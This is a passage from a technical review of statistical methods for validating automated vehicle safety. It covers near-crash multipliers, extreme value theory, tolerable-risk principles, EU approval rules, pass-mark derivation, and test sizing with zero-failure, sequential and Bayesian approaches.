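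The fewer severe crashes used to estimate a multiplier, the less precise it is. If the figure of 16 came from 160 near-crashes and ten severe crashes, for example, chance variation in the number of severe crashes alone would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 33. Multipliers also depend on what counts as severe, and Bärgman and colleagues estimate them separately for different severity levels. To use a multiplier for severe crashes in a claim about deaths, a developer also needs the ratio of severe crashes to deaths.

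### When the system changes the ratio

The calculation above assumes that preventing 80 percent of rear-end near-crashes also prevents 80 percent of severe rear-end crashes. Bärgman and colleagues make the same assumption in their main demonstration, which uses hypothetical reduction rates, but warn that it may often be unjustified. Suppose the system prevents the mild events, where an attentive driver would have braked in time anyway, but not the fast ones. There might then be one severe crash for every 23 of the 230 remaining near-crashes. The fleet would still have ten severe rear-end crashes, as many as before, but dividing 230 by the multiplier of 115 would give an estimate of two.

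Bärgman and colleagues add that the correlation could even be negative. This could plausibly happen with automated driving. A near-crash usually requires somebody to notice the danger and escape it. An automated car could keep a longer gap than most drivers and rarely have to brake hard, but occasionally fail to detect a stationary lorry and drive into it without braking. That would be a severe crash with no near-crash before it. If such failures outnumbered the crashes that careful following prevented, near-crashes would fall while severe crashes rose.

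Either change would violate Prentice's condition, and human driving data cannot show whether it has happened. A developer would have to wait for enough severe crashes involving the system to measure the new ratio directly.

### Extrapolating from near-crashes to crashes

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare, extreme values, lets researchers use a test vehicle's own close calls to estimate how often it will crash, without borrowing a ratio from human drivers. Civil engineers first used it to work out what forces a structure must withstand over a long life. Given several years of sea levels, for instance, it can estimate how often the sea will top a wall of a certain height. For a car, researchers replace the sea level with a threat metric, a number that shows how close the car is to a collision, and the top of the wall with the value at which a collision happens or becomes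 unavoidable. They fit a curve to the vehicle's close calls and extend it to that value.

Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describes two ways of choosing the data. The block maxima method divides the driving into equal blocks and keeps the worst value from each, which wastes data when several close calls fall in one block. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps the values above a chosen threshold, u. If the threshold is high enough, these values approximately follow a standard family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an event that has passed u also passes a higher value x is then:

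P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, describes how far events typically go beyond the threshold. The shape, ξ, describes how quickly events become rarer as they get more extreme. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), and when ξ is negative, there is a value that no event can exceed.

The Brake Threat Number is one possible metric. It divides the braking a car needs to avoid a collision by the most its brakes can deliver, so at 1 the car is at the limit of what braking can prevent. Suppose test cars drive 250,000 kilometres without a collision and have 200 separate events above 0.5, with σ at 0.1. The estimated distance between collisions depends strongly on the shape:

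| Shape, ξ | Chance that an event above 0.5 reaches 1 | Estimated distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 72,000 km |
| 0 | 0.67% | 186,000 km |
| −0.1 | 0.098% | 1.28 million km |
| −0.2 | 0 | No collisions at any distance |

With 200 events, the 95 percent interval for ξ is roughly the estimate plus or minus 0.14, so the data could barely separate the first three rows. The method can estimate a collision rate from a test with no collisions. That estimate may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, though more driving narrows the range.

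The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. If u is too low, the sample includes ordinary driving and the formula no longer fits, while too high a threshold leaves too few events. Analysts often try several thresholds and look for a range where ξ stays constant. Åsljung notes that this can be difficult and often relies on experience. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, chose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once. They applied the method to field data from Volvo cars and estimated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals.

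Those intervals allow for a limited sample, but not for a break in the relationship between close calls and collisions. Extrapolation works only if collisions are more extreme versions of the events in the data. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume this for their own method in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, where they treat potential collisions as both preceding real ones and continuing from safe interactions. The car that fails to see a stationary lorry may violate this assumption, because its mild close calls come from following traffic and its worst collision comes from a detection failure. If no such failure occurs during the test, the fitted curve contains no information about it. Jonasson and Rootzen used extreme value methods to find their discrepancy in human driving, so it is a warning about this kind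 of extrapolation.

### The choice of threat metric

A given value of a threat metric also has to indicate the same level of threat in different situations, because the fit pools them. Time-to-collision does this poorly. If a car approaches a slower vehicle that keeps a constant speed, the braking it needs is the closing speed divided by twice the time-to-collision. At a time-to-collision of 1 second and a closing speed of 2 metres per second, the car has to slow by 1 metre per second every second, which any driver can do. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it has to slow by 10. If its brakes can manage only 8, braking can no longer prevent a collision. The time-to-collision is the same in both cases, but the Brake Threat Numbers are 0.125 and 1.25.

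Åsljung compared types of metric on field data from human drivers, first on a small sample and then on 250,000 kilometres. A metric based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave more credible collision rates. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) reports that the choice of metric significantly changed the conclusions drawn from the same data. Unless a developer commits to a metric before the test, it could therefore try several and publish the most favourable estimate.

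The main comparison with real crash rates is in Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017). They estimated a collision rate from the 250,000 kilometres, which contained no collisions, and found it reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. However, they could fit the model in two ways, and when they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly better than average. They attributed this to the use of trained test drivers. That is plausible, but the drivers would also have appeared better than average if the fit had underestimated the risk of collision.

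Even if this method estimates the collision rate correctly, a claim about serious injuries also requires knowing what share of collisions cause them. Åsljung's work covers only collisions with other vehicles, so it provides no direct evidence about pedestrians, who matter most for the braking car.

Jiao and colleagues try to make events comparable by accounting for the circumstances. They train a neural network on normal driving, without crash labels, to learn how much space road users usually leave each other, depending on speed, weather and other conditions. The risk score depends on how unusual the present gap is for its circumstances. A score of 3 means that the gap would have an even chance of being the smallest in 1,000 comparable encounters. They tested the method on 2,591 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, and a basic version gave a median of 2.6 seconds' warning. This is good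 evidence that the score can identify danger early, but it does not show how many near-crashes turn into crashes.

### Thresholds tuned on human drivers

Most conflict counts still use a fixed threshold. *Investigation of Key Safety Measures for Pre and Post-Deployment* (2025) notes that researchers typically treat a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds as critical for both human-driven and automated vehicles. This threshold is debatable even for human drivers. According to *Simulating the Unseen*, many events below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers don't agree on which values indicate danger, except for very low ones.

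The 2025 study tried to find a conflict threshold suited to automated vehicles. The researchers found that these vehicles, when following other traffic, had mean reaction times of 0.95 seconds on freeways and 1.05 seconds on arterial roads. They used these times as the thresholds, found no conflicts in their data, and took this as proof of the vehicles' safety benefits.

That conclusion goes too far, because lowering a threshold can only reduce the number of conflicts, which may account for some of the good result. The new threshold also leaves no time for braking. A car that needs 0.95 seconds to react to a hazard 0.95 seconds ahead reaches it just as the brakes come on. Some reactions will be slower than the mean, and responding to a pedestrian who steps off the kerb is harder than following a car that gradually slows. How informative it is to find no events also depends on the amount of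 exposure, as the zero-failure rule shows.

If the 1.5-second threshold is the same for everyone, a car that reliably reacts faster than a person can have more events below it without being more dangerous. But when that car brakes sharply in front of a human driver, the human's reaction time still matters. The threshold should therefore depend on who has to respond and how much braking they need. The Brake Threat Number accounts for the braking needed, since it is based on what the brakes can do, but it does not show whether the system will use them in time.

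Road engineers have a similar problem with crash modification factors, the numbers by which they multiply expected crashes after a change to a road. Existing factors summarise decades of human driving in North America. *Surrogate-based Transferability of Crash Modification Factors* uses surrogates to study how they might carry over to traffic that includes automated vehicles. It represents the causes of a crash as a graph, with arrows from cause to effect, and relies on certain conditions holding in that graph. The same approach shows the problem with reusing the 1.5-second threshold, because whether a short time-to-collision leads to a crash depends on the driver's reaction, and automation replaces the driver. Developers who want to use the threshold in a pass mark therefore have to remeasure how often events below it end in a collision, for each scenario and with the automated system driving.

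## Deriving the pass mark from a tolerable level of harm

A developer that knows how often a proxy event ends in harm can work backwards from a tolerable rate of harm to a pass mark. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the tolerable rate and justifying the other numbers is harder.

### Where the tolerable level comes from

ISO 21448 names four principles that can justify an acceptance criterion, and permits others:

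- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new system to carry no more risk than an equivalent existing one, so an automated motorway car could be no more dangerous than manual driving on the same motorways.
- Positive risk balance requires a reduction in harm compared with human driving, so an automated car would have to injure and kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
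- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires developers to keep reducing a risk while the cost is reasonable, so a car that already matched human drivers would still need an affordable sensor that prevented more deaths.
- MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") limits each technical system to a small fraction of the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, so the limit for a car would not depend on how well people drive.

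Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, give figures for these principles. A railway standard allows each technical system to cause one-twentieth of the death rate at about age ten, when it is lowest, or about 2.5 deaths per million people a year. For ALARP, they cite an upper limit near the risk of dying on the road and a lower limit near the risk of being struck by lightning. Risk is unacceptable above the upper limit, and nobody expects further reductions below the lower one. The last column below converts these limits for someone who travels 10,000 miles a year.

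| Limit | Deaths per person per year | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| MEM | 1 in 400,000 | 0.025 |
| ALARP, lower | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |

The rate for human drivers in the US was 1.09 in RAND's calculations, although this also includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles. A car that matched this rate would satisfy GAMAB but exceed the MEM limit more than fortyfold. Junietz and colleagues add that people accept much less risk when they have not chosen it, which suggests a stricter limit for pedestrians than for the car's passengers.

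Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a conference preview from the German research organisation, describes an objection to all four principles. A rate such as 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour looks tiny to one driver but can matter across a fleet. If a million cars each use a driver-assistance system for 3,000 hours, that rate implies three deaths. The proposed alternative is "effectively no fleet incidents", which would require the tolerable rate to fall as the fleet grew. Keeping expected deaths in this fleet to 0.1, for example, would require a rate of no more than one death per 30 billion hours.

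That strictness makes sense for driver assistance, whose errors add to the driver's own, but it is harder to defend for a system that replaces the driver. Human drivers averaging 25 miles per hour would cause about 800 deaths over the same three billion hours, so the stricter limit could block a system that would save hundreds of lives.

### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including shuttles and cars that park themselves. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives its validation targets from them. The manufacturer must consider the state of the art and, where available, accident data and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles".

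A footnote suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

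Because the suggested rate is per hour, the number of deaths it allows per mile depends on speed. A shuttle averaging 15 miles per hour could cause 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles and still meet the limit, while a lorry averaging 60 could cause 0.17. A manufacturer that converts between the two units therefore has to justify the speed it assumes.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules but left point 7.1.1 unchanged. For automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h, however, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. The manufacturer still chooses the tolerable level of harm but no longer chooses the test result needed to pass.

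### From tolerable harm to a pass mark

For one type of hazardous situation, the rate of harm is a product of three factors:

harm rate = rate of hazardous situations × probability of the failure × probability of harm given the failure

The developer sets the harm rate to the tolerable level and solves for the probability of the failure. In the pedestrian-braking example, the tolerable level is 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per mile, conflicts occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per mile, and a late response causes a serious injury with probability 0.1:

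pass mark = 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 10⁻³

This is the familiar limit of one late response per 1,000 conflicts. Each number on the right-hand side is an assumption the developer must check later.

| Assumption | Value | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of serious injuries | 1 per 100 million miles | The benchmark comes from different roads or drivers |
| Rate of pedestrian conflicts | 1 per 10,000 miles | The car chooses busier streets or passes closer to people |
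| Serious injuries per late response | 1 in 10 | Late responses happen at higher speeds or involve frailer people |

An example in an annex to ISO 21448 starts instead from the rate at which the vehicle does something hazardous:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

Here A_H is the tolerable rate of harm and R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt somebody, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the resulting harm is severe enough to count.

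Suppose the car sometimes brakes for no reason. Another vehicle is following closely 20 percent of the time, its driver cannot stop in 10 percent of those cases, and 5 percent of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury. The product of these probabilities is 0.001, so at the same tolerable injury rate, the car may brake unnecessarily once per 100,000 miles.

Betschinske and colleagues also examine a cruder derivation in the annex, which allows an emergency-braking system to brake unnecessarily as often as human drivers have rear-end collisions. This is cautious in one respect, because most unnecessary braking causes no collision. But it does not account for the rear-end collisions that such systems fail to prevent. If a system prevents only 40 out of 100 collisions, allowing it to cause up to 100 others could make the roads more dangerous. Betschinske and colleagues suggest an additional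 factor to correct for this.

### A modular braking argument

Some researchers divide the risk further so that engineers can test parts of the vehicle separately. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, demonstrate this for a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. They don't claim the example is realistic, and it treats unnecessary braking as harmless, for instance.

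The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If road statistics show less than one object per 100 km, and tests show that the car fails to brake in time for less than one object in 1,000, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per km.

The car gets several chances to detect each object as it approaches. With ten frames and a 10 percent chance of missing the object in each, the probability of missing it in all ten would be only 10⁻¹⁰ if the errors were independent. But misses tend to cluster on the same objects, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a miss in the best frame means a miss in every other frame. The probability of missing the object in every frame can then be as high as 10 percent. They assume independent errors only when trying to prove that a car is unsafe, because that assumption favours the car.

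The argument still relies on other independence assumptions. It assumes that the rate at which a car meets objects depends only on the environment, although a real car's route and driving style also affect what it meets. Test frames must also be chosen independently of the detector's output, or the sample will leave out many of the objects the detector misses.

Independence matters even more when sensors are redundant. Suppose a camera and a lidar (a laser sensor) each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car fails only if both do. If their misses are independent, the car fails once in a million cases. But if 5 percent of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the lidar, the car fails at least 50 times as often. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers can use this kind of calculation only after analysing shared causes of failure, and that some statistical models allow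 for dependence between sensor errors.

### From vehicle risk to perception requirements

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, derive requirements for a vehicle's perception software, and then for its sensors, from a limit for the whole vehicle. Their limit is 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which an earlier thesis calculated from US accident rates. They attribute it to positive risk balance in one place and to MEM in another. It cannot be a MEM limit in the sense used above, because for someone who travels 300 hours a year it implies about 80 times the annual risk that MEM allows.

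The researchers simulated cars following each other in recorded highway traffic and made the rear car fail to detect the one ahead. The share of situations that ended in a collision gave the risk of a one-second miss at each distance. They then looked for the set of miss-rate limits, by distance, that would need the least testing while keeping the total risk within the overall limit. These limits were about five misses per million hours below 25 metres, rising to about 1,600 at 175 to 200 metres. This is a clear improvement on a single miss-rate limit, which would treat a miss at 10 metres the same as one at 190.

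The calculation adds the risks from different failures. The failures don't have to be independent, because any overlap only makes the sum overstate the risk. The assumptions about which risks to leave out are more questionable. Yu and colleagues assume that planning software and actuators, such as brakes and steering, add negligible risk, and their worked example ignores false detections. This leaves the whole tolerable rate for missed objects.

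For a car at 130 km/h approaching another at 80 km/h, Yu and colleagues allow the estimated position to be wrong by up to 17 metres. They chose this limit to keep the speed difference in any resulting collision to 50 km/h or less. They set no limit on how often such collisions may happen.

To set requirements for the camera and lidar, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. In testing, the tracking software had a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per video frame. They concluded that this met the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for objects 25 to 50 metres away, but the comparison does not support that conclusion because the figures have different units. At ten frames per second, the measured rate would mean about five missed frames an hour. Missing one frame is much less dangerous than missing an object for a full second, but the test did not establish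 how often the longer misses occur.

### Missing terms in the formula

Yu and colleagues describe the quantitative guidance in ISO 21448 as minimal. Putze and colleagues identify errors in the annex formula. It treats its probabilities as independent of the system, and it drops conditions that should carry through the chain. For example, the probability of severe harm should depend on what the car did wrong as well as on whether anyone could control the situation, because a late response may still reduce the speed of impact, while a complete miss does not. Yu and colleagues cite this criticism, but their own formula drops the same conditions.

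The annex formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm. If the limits allow late responses and unnecessary braking to cause one serious injury each per 100 million miles, they allow two in total. Splitting the tolerable rate equally between the two behaviours would halve both limits, to one late response per 2,000 conflicts and one unnecessary braking per 200,000 miles.

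Putze and colleagues propose adding up every known route to the harm:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

T is a triggering condition, B the hazardous behaviour, E the hazardous event and H the harm. In one of their examples, ice slides off a lorry and injures people in the automated car, either because the car was following too closely or because it swerved badly. The sum should include both routes. The probability of being behind a lorry also depends on the car, since a car that uses motorways more will meet more lorries.

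This repair fixes the algebra, but developers still need values for the probabilities. Putze and colleagues leave open how to estimate them, and each one needs either its own validation for the system or a reason why validation is unnecessary. The bound also holds only if the list of routes is complete, because the calculated risk leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

### Averages and fleet size

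The benchmark can also be misleading. In *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022) object that developers usually base it on an average from fatality databases or driving studies, often without considering the operational design domain or the kind of drivers involved. In their worked example, the results changed drastically once they included such factors.

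Suppose human drivers cause 0.5 serious injuries per 100 million miles by day and 3 at night, and drive 80 percent of their miles by day. Their average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. An automated car that drives only by day could meet a limit of 1 and still cause serious injuries at twice the human daytime rate. With a limit of 0.5 and the same conflict and injury figures, the pass mark for late responses would be one in 2,000.

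The obvious fix is to use a benchmark from the conditions in which the car will operate, as the EU definition of unreasonable risk requires. The choice of drivers also matters, because a national average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a car can beat that average but still drive less safely than a careful person. Developers can also calculate risk separately for each scenario. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes multiplying each scenario's crash probability, consequences and exposure, then adding the results across the operational design domain. Finer divisions make the benchmark more relevant but leave fewer crashes from which to estimate each part.

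Madala, Erdos and colleagues address the opposite problem of criteria too strict to test in a later paper, *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* (2023). They give examples of 10⁻¹² incidents per hour or mile, with validation targets of 10¹³ miles. They propose accounting for fleet size, vehicle lifetime and annual mileage, and ask whether statistics from about 276 million US vehicles apply to a fleet of 100.

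Total harm depends on fleet size. If 100 cars each drive 100,000 miles, they cover 10 million miles, and at the human rate we would expect them to cause only about 0.11 deaths. But a small fleet does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian who meets one of its cars. Small fleet size can therefore justify a limited trial under uncertainty, but it is a poor reason to accept a higher rate of harm per mile.

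### Allowing for uncertain factors

Even with the right benchmark and a complete formula, the pass mark depends on estimates. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the ISO decomposition of the tolerable harm rate includes no confidence levels for its factors. A developer can correct this by replacing each estimate with a cautious upper bound. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* gives a rule for combining these bounds. If each of two bounds has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 percent, even if the data are not independent.

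Suppose the braking car's conflict rate comes from 100 conflicts in a million miles, and the injury probability from ten serious injuries in 100 late responses. The 95 percent upper bounds are about 1.18 conflicts per 10,000 miles and 0.164 injuries per late response. The pass mark becomes:

10⁻⁸ / (1.18 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.164) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻⁴

That is about one late response in 1,900 conflicts, roughly half the original pass mark. More data would bring the pass mark back towards one in 1,000 if the original estimates were correct. These bounds allow only for chance variation in the data, not for changes to the software after data collection.

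## Deciding pass or fail before release

A pass mark of one late response per 1,000 conflicts doesn't specify how many conflicts the developer has to test or what should happen when the car responds late in one.

### Rules about events and rules about rates

Whether a single late response fails the car depends on the type of rule it breaks. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish prescriptive rules from risk-based ones. They were working on MUSICC, a British project to build a database of test scenarios for approving automated vehicles. A prescriptive rule must hold in every test, so one violation fails the system. For example, the car must never cause a collision while everyone else behaves reasonably. A risk-based rule limits how often a bad outcome may occur, so a developer needs many tests to judge whether the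 car meets it. Myers and Saigol use risk-based rules for crashes that follow from other people's unreasonable behaviour, because even a good driver cannot avoid all of them.

One way to set the limit for a type of scenario is to divide the tolerable rate of harm per hour by the number of times the scenario occurs per hour. The limit covers outcomes of a given severity or worse, so a car cannot reduce its count of safety-margin violations by crashing instead. However, each type of scenario is allowed the full tolerable rate, so a car exactly at the limit in 50 types of scenario would cause harm at 50 times that rate.

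A car that breaks a prescriptive rule once in 10,000 tests has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a violation and almost no chance of getting through 100,000. A pass therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of tests, and a developer that tests less is more likely to pass. With a risk-based rule, extra tests make the estimated rate more precise, so good systems are more likely to pass and bad ones are more likely to fail.

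A risk-based rule can also give an inconclusive result. Myers and Saigol imagine 10 million simulated tests of a car that is allowed at most one severe crash per 10 million. Having no crashes doesn't show that the car meets the limit, because a car exactly at the limit would also have none 37 percent of the time. Two crashes don't show that it exceeds the limit either. Myers and Saigol put the chance of that result at 18 percent for a car at the limit, but this is the chance of exactly two crashes. The relevant figure is the chance of two or more, which is 26 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, anything from zero to three crashes is inconclusive. A regulator that presumes a car safe until the data show otherwise would approve it after three crashes, while one that requires proof of safety would reject it after none.

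### Sizing the test

If the developer has to prove that the braking car is safe, the zero-failure rule at 95 percent confidence gives the number of conflicts, n, that the car must get through without a late response:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ 2,995

On ordinary roads, that takes about 30 million miles instead of 300 million. The reduction comes entirely from the assumed one-in-ten chance of injury. If the true chance is one in five, passing shows only that the car causes fewer than two serious injuries per 100 million miles, a limit twice the tolerable rate. In that case, the developer should have tested 5,990 conflicts.

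The more cautious pass mark of one in 1,900, which allows for uncertainty in the conflict rate and the injury probability, requires about 5,700 conflicts. Even then, the guaranteed confidence in the injury claim is only 85 percent, not 95 percent, because each of the two estimates has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low and the test adds another 5 percent chance of error.

ISO 21448 does not require a specific confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67 percent. At that level, the braking car would need only about 1,100 conflicts, but a car exactly at the pass mark would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

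### The cost to good systems

The zero-failure test often fails cars that meet the requirement. A car with half the permitted rate of late responses has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 conflicts without a late response, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has about a 74 percent chance. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a car would need to respond late only once in 58,000 conflicts, which is 1/58 of the permitted rate.

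Allowing some late responses helps, provided the test gets longer. If the developer allows k of them, it has to choose a number of conflicts n large enough that a car at the pass mark would have k or fewer at most 5 percent of the time. With λ = 0.001 × n as the number expected at the pass mark, the condition is approximately:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!) ≤ 0.05

| Late responses allowed | Conflicts needed | Miles on ordinary roads | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
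|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 30 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63 million | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105 million | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 170 million | 77% | Over 99% |

In every row, a car at the pass mark has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer allowed one late response but still stopped at 2,995 conflicts, that chance would rise to 20 percent.

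The developer also has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose it plans to allow none, sees one, and extends the test to 4,700 conflicts under the next row's rule. The chance of passing a car at the pass mark is then about 7.6 percent, and a second such extension raises it to about 9.4 percent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this type, so the developer has to modify the system and start again. However, each new attempt gives a car that is no better another 5 percent chance of passing. Over ten attempts, a car that stays at the pass mark has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once.

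A sequential test lets the developer check results as they arrive. The best-known version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares how likely the results are under two different failure rates. Suppose the developer wants about a 5 percent chance of passing a car whose late-response rate is at the pass mark, and about a 20 percent chance of failing a car with half that rate. The car passes after 5,545 conflicts without a late response, and each late response raises that requirement by 1,386 conflicts. The car fails if late responses come too quickly, for example three in the first 1,042 conflicts.

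This test is longer than the zero-failure test for a car with no late responses, but one late response no longer forces a restart. Betschinske and colleagues calculated that at 99 percent confidence, Wald's test can require less distance than the zero-failure test only if it fails good systems more than 92 percent of the time. They also criticise an earlier proposal to use it for driver assistance, because the two rates chosen there shortened the test but gave up the guaranteed limit on the chance of passing an unsafe system.

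### Using earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a car before the final test, from component tests or earlier models. Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, but the result depends on the developer's prior belief. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives the same distance as the zero-failure rule. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and would cut the braking test to about 1,920 conflicts without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

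Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to use earlier evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies it when developers can state only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. Many priors fit that belief, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that earlier versions covered only tests without failures, which is unrealistic for autonomous vehicles, and uses a more general form.

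Suppose the developer starts out 80 percent confident that the braking car responds late in at most one conflict in 10,000. The worst prior that fits this belief puts an 80 percent probability on a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 20 percent on a rate just above the pass mark. After n conflicts without a late response, the developer's confidence that the car meets the pass mark is:

(0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

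This reaches 95 percent after about 1,730 conflicts. A developer that started 90 percent confident would need only 830, while one that started 50 percent confident would need 3,270, more than the ordinary test requires. A developer that started 95 percent confident would need no test. The method protects against reading too much into a partial belief, but it does not check whether the belief was justified.

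*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible level. It also requires all testing to use the same software version. This is difficult for companies that update their software often, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change can shift a system's behaviour.

Poor records can also undermine a Bayesian argument. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. A coarse log may record only that the monitor failed, without distinguishing a missed danger from a false alarm. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to be conservative.

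Keeping a better log is hard because, when the monitor makes the car brake and nobody is hurt, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad assume that these reconstructions are correct, so their results do not cover errors in them.

### Staged and simulated conflicts

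Staging conflicts on a track or in simulation removes the need to drive the 30 million miles. But the developer chooses which conflicts to test, and that choice can determine the result.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, treat ordinary driving as a random sample from the operational profile, the distribution of situations that a system meets in use. Staged tests do not follow this profile, so the developer has to estimate a failure rate for each kind of situation and weight it by how often that kind occurs:

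overall failure rate = Σ (share of real conflicts × failure rate in that kind of conflict)

Suppose the braking car responds late once in 2,000 ordinary conflicts and five times in 1,000 conflicts where a child runs out from behind a parked van. The overall rate is six in 3,000, or 0.002, which is twice the pass mark. If the conflicts involving a child make up 2 percent of conflicts on real roads, the weighted rate is 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.00059, which is below the pass mark. If they make up 20 percent, it is 0.0014, which is above it. The same test results can therefore lead to a pass or a fail, depending on how common these conflicts are, which the developer can learn only from real-road data. The developer also needs confidence limits for each of the two late-response rates, since one late response is a weak basis for estimating a rate.

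Importance sampling means deliberately choosing hard cases and then correcting for how often they really occur. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use it on a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They vary the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, generate an image for each combination, and record whether the network misses the runway. They then fit a statistical model to the results to predict where failures are likely, and use it to choose further cases that explore untested conditions, locate the boundary between success and failure, and find failures that are likely in operation. The method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than the alternatives, with orders of magnitude fewer simulations, and the developers were using it to supplement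 the aircraft's certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

A street is harder to describe than a runway approach, and Betschinske and colleagues note that importance sampling becomes difficult when many parameters matter. They found no study that had used it to reduce road testing. Testing only selected points also relies on the system behaving similarly between those points, which researchers have shown is not always true.

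Many developers instead stop testing when their scenarios cover enough of the operational design domain. Zhao and colleagues object that even full coverage gives no estimate of the remaining risk. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough.

Testing hard scenarios is also not always the best way to find the faults that matter most. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those would hardly improve safety. Suppose a fault affects only one of 100 types of conflict, and that type makes up 20 percent of conflicts on the road. A fifth of the conflicts in ordinary driving would then test the fault, compared with only 1 percent of staged tests split equally among the types. Staged tests have the advantage when the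 affected type is rare on the road.

### Checking the simulator

When tests are simulated, engineers also need to know whether the simulated car fails as often as the real one. They often replay recorded sensor data through new software. Betschinske and colleagues consider this useful when only the software has changed. A new sensor, or the same sensor mounted elsewhere, requires new recordings or a validated way to convert the old ones.

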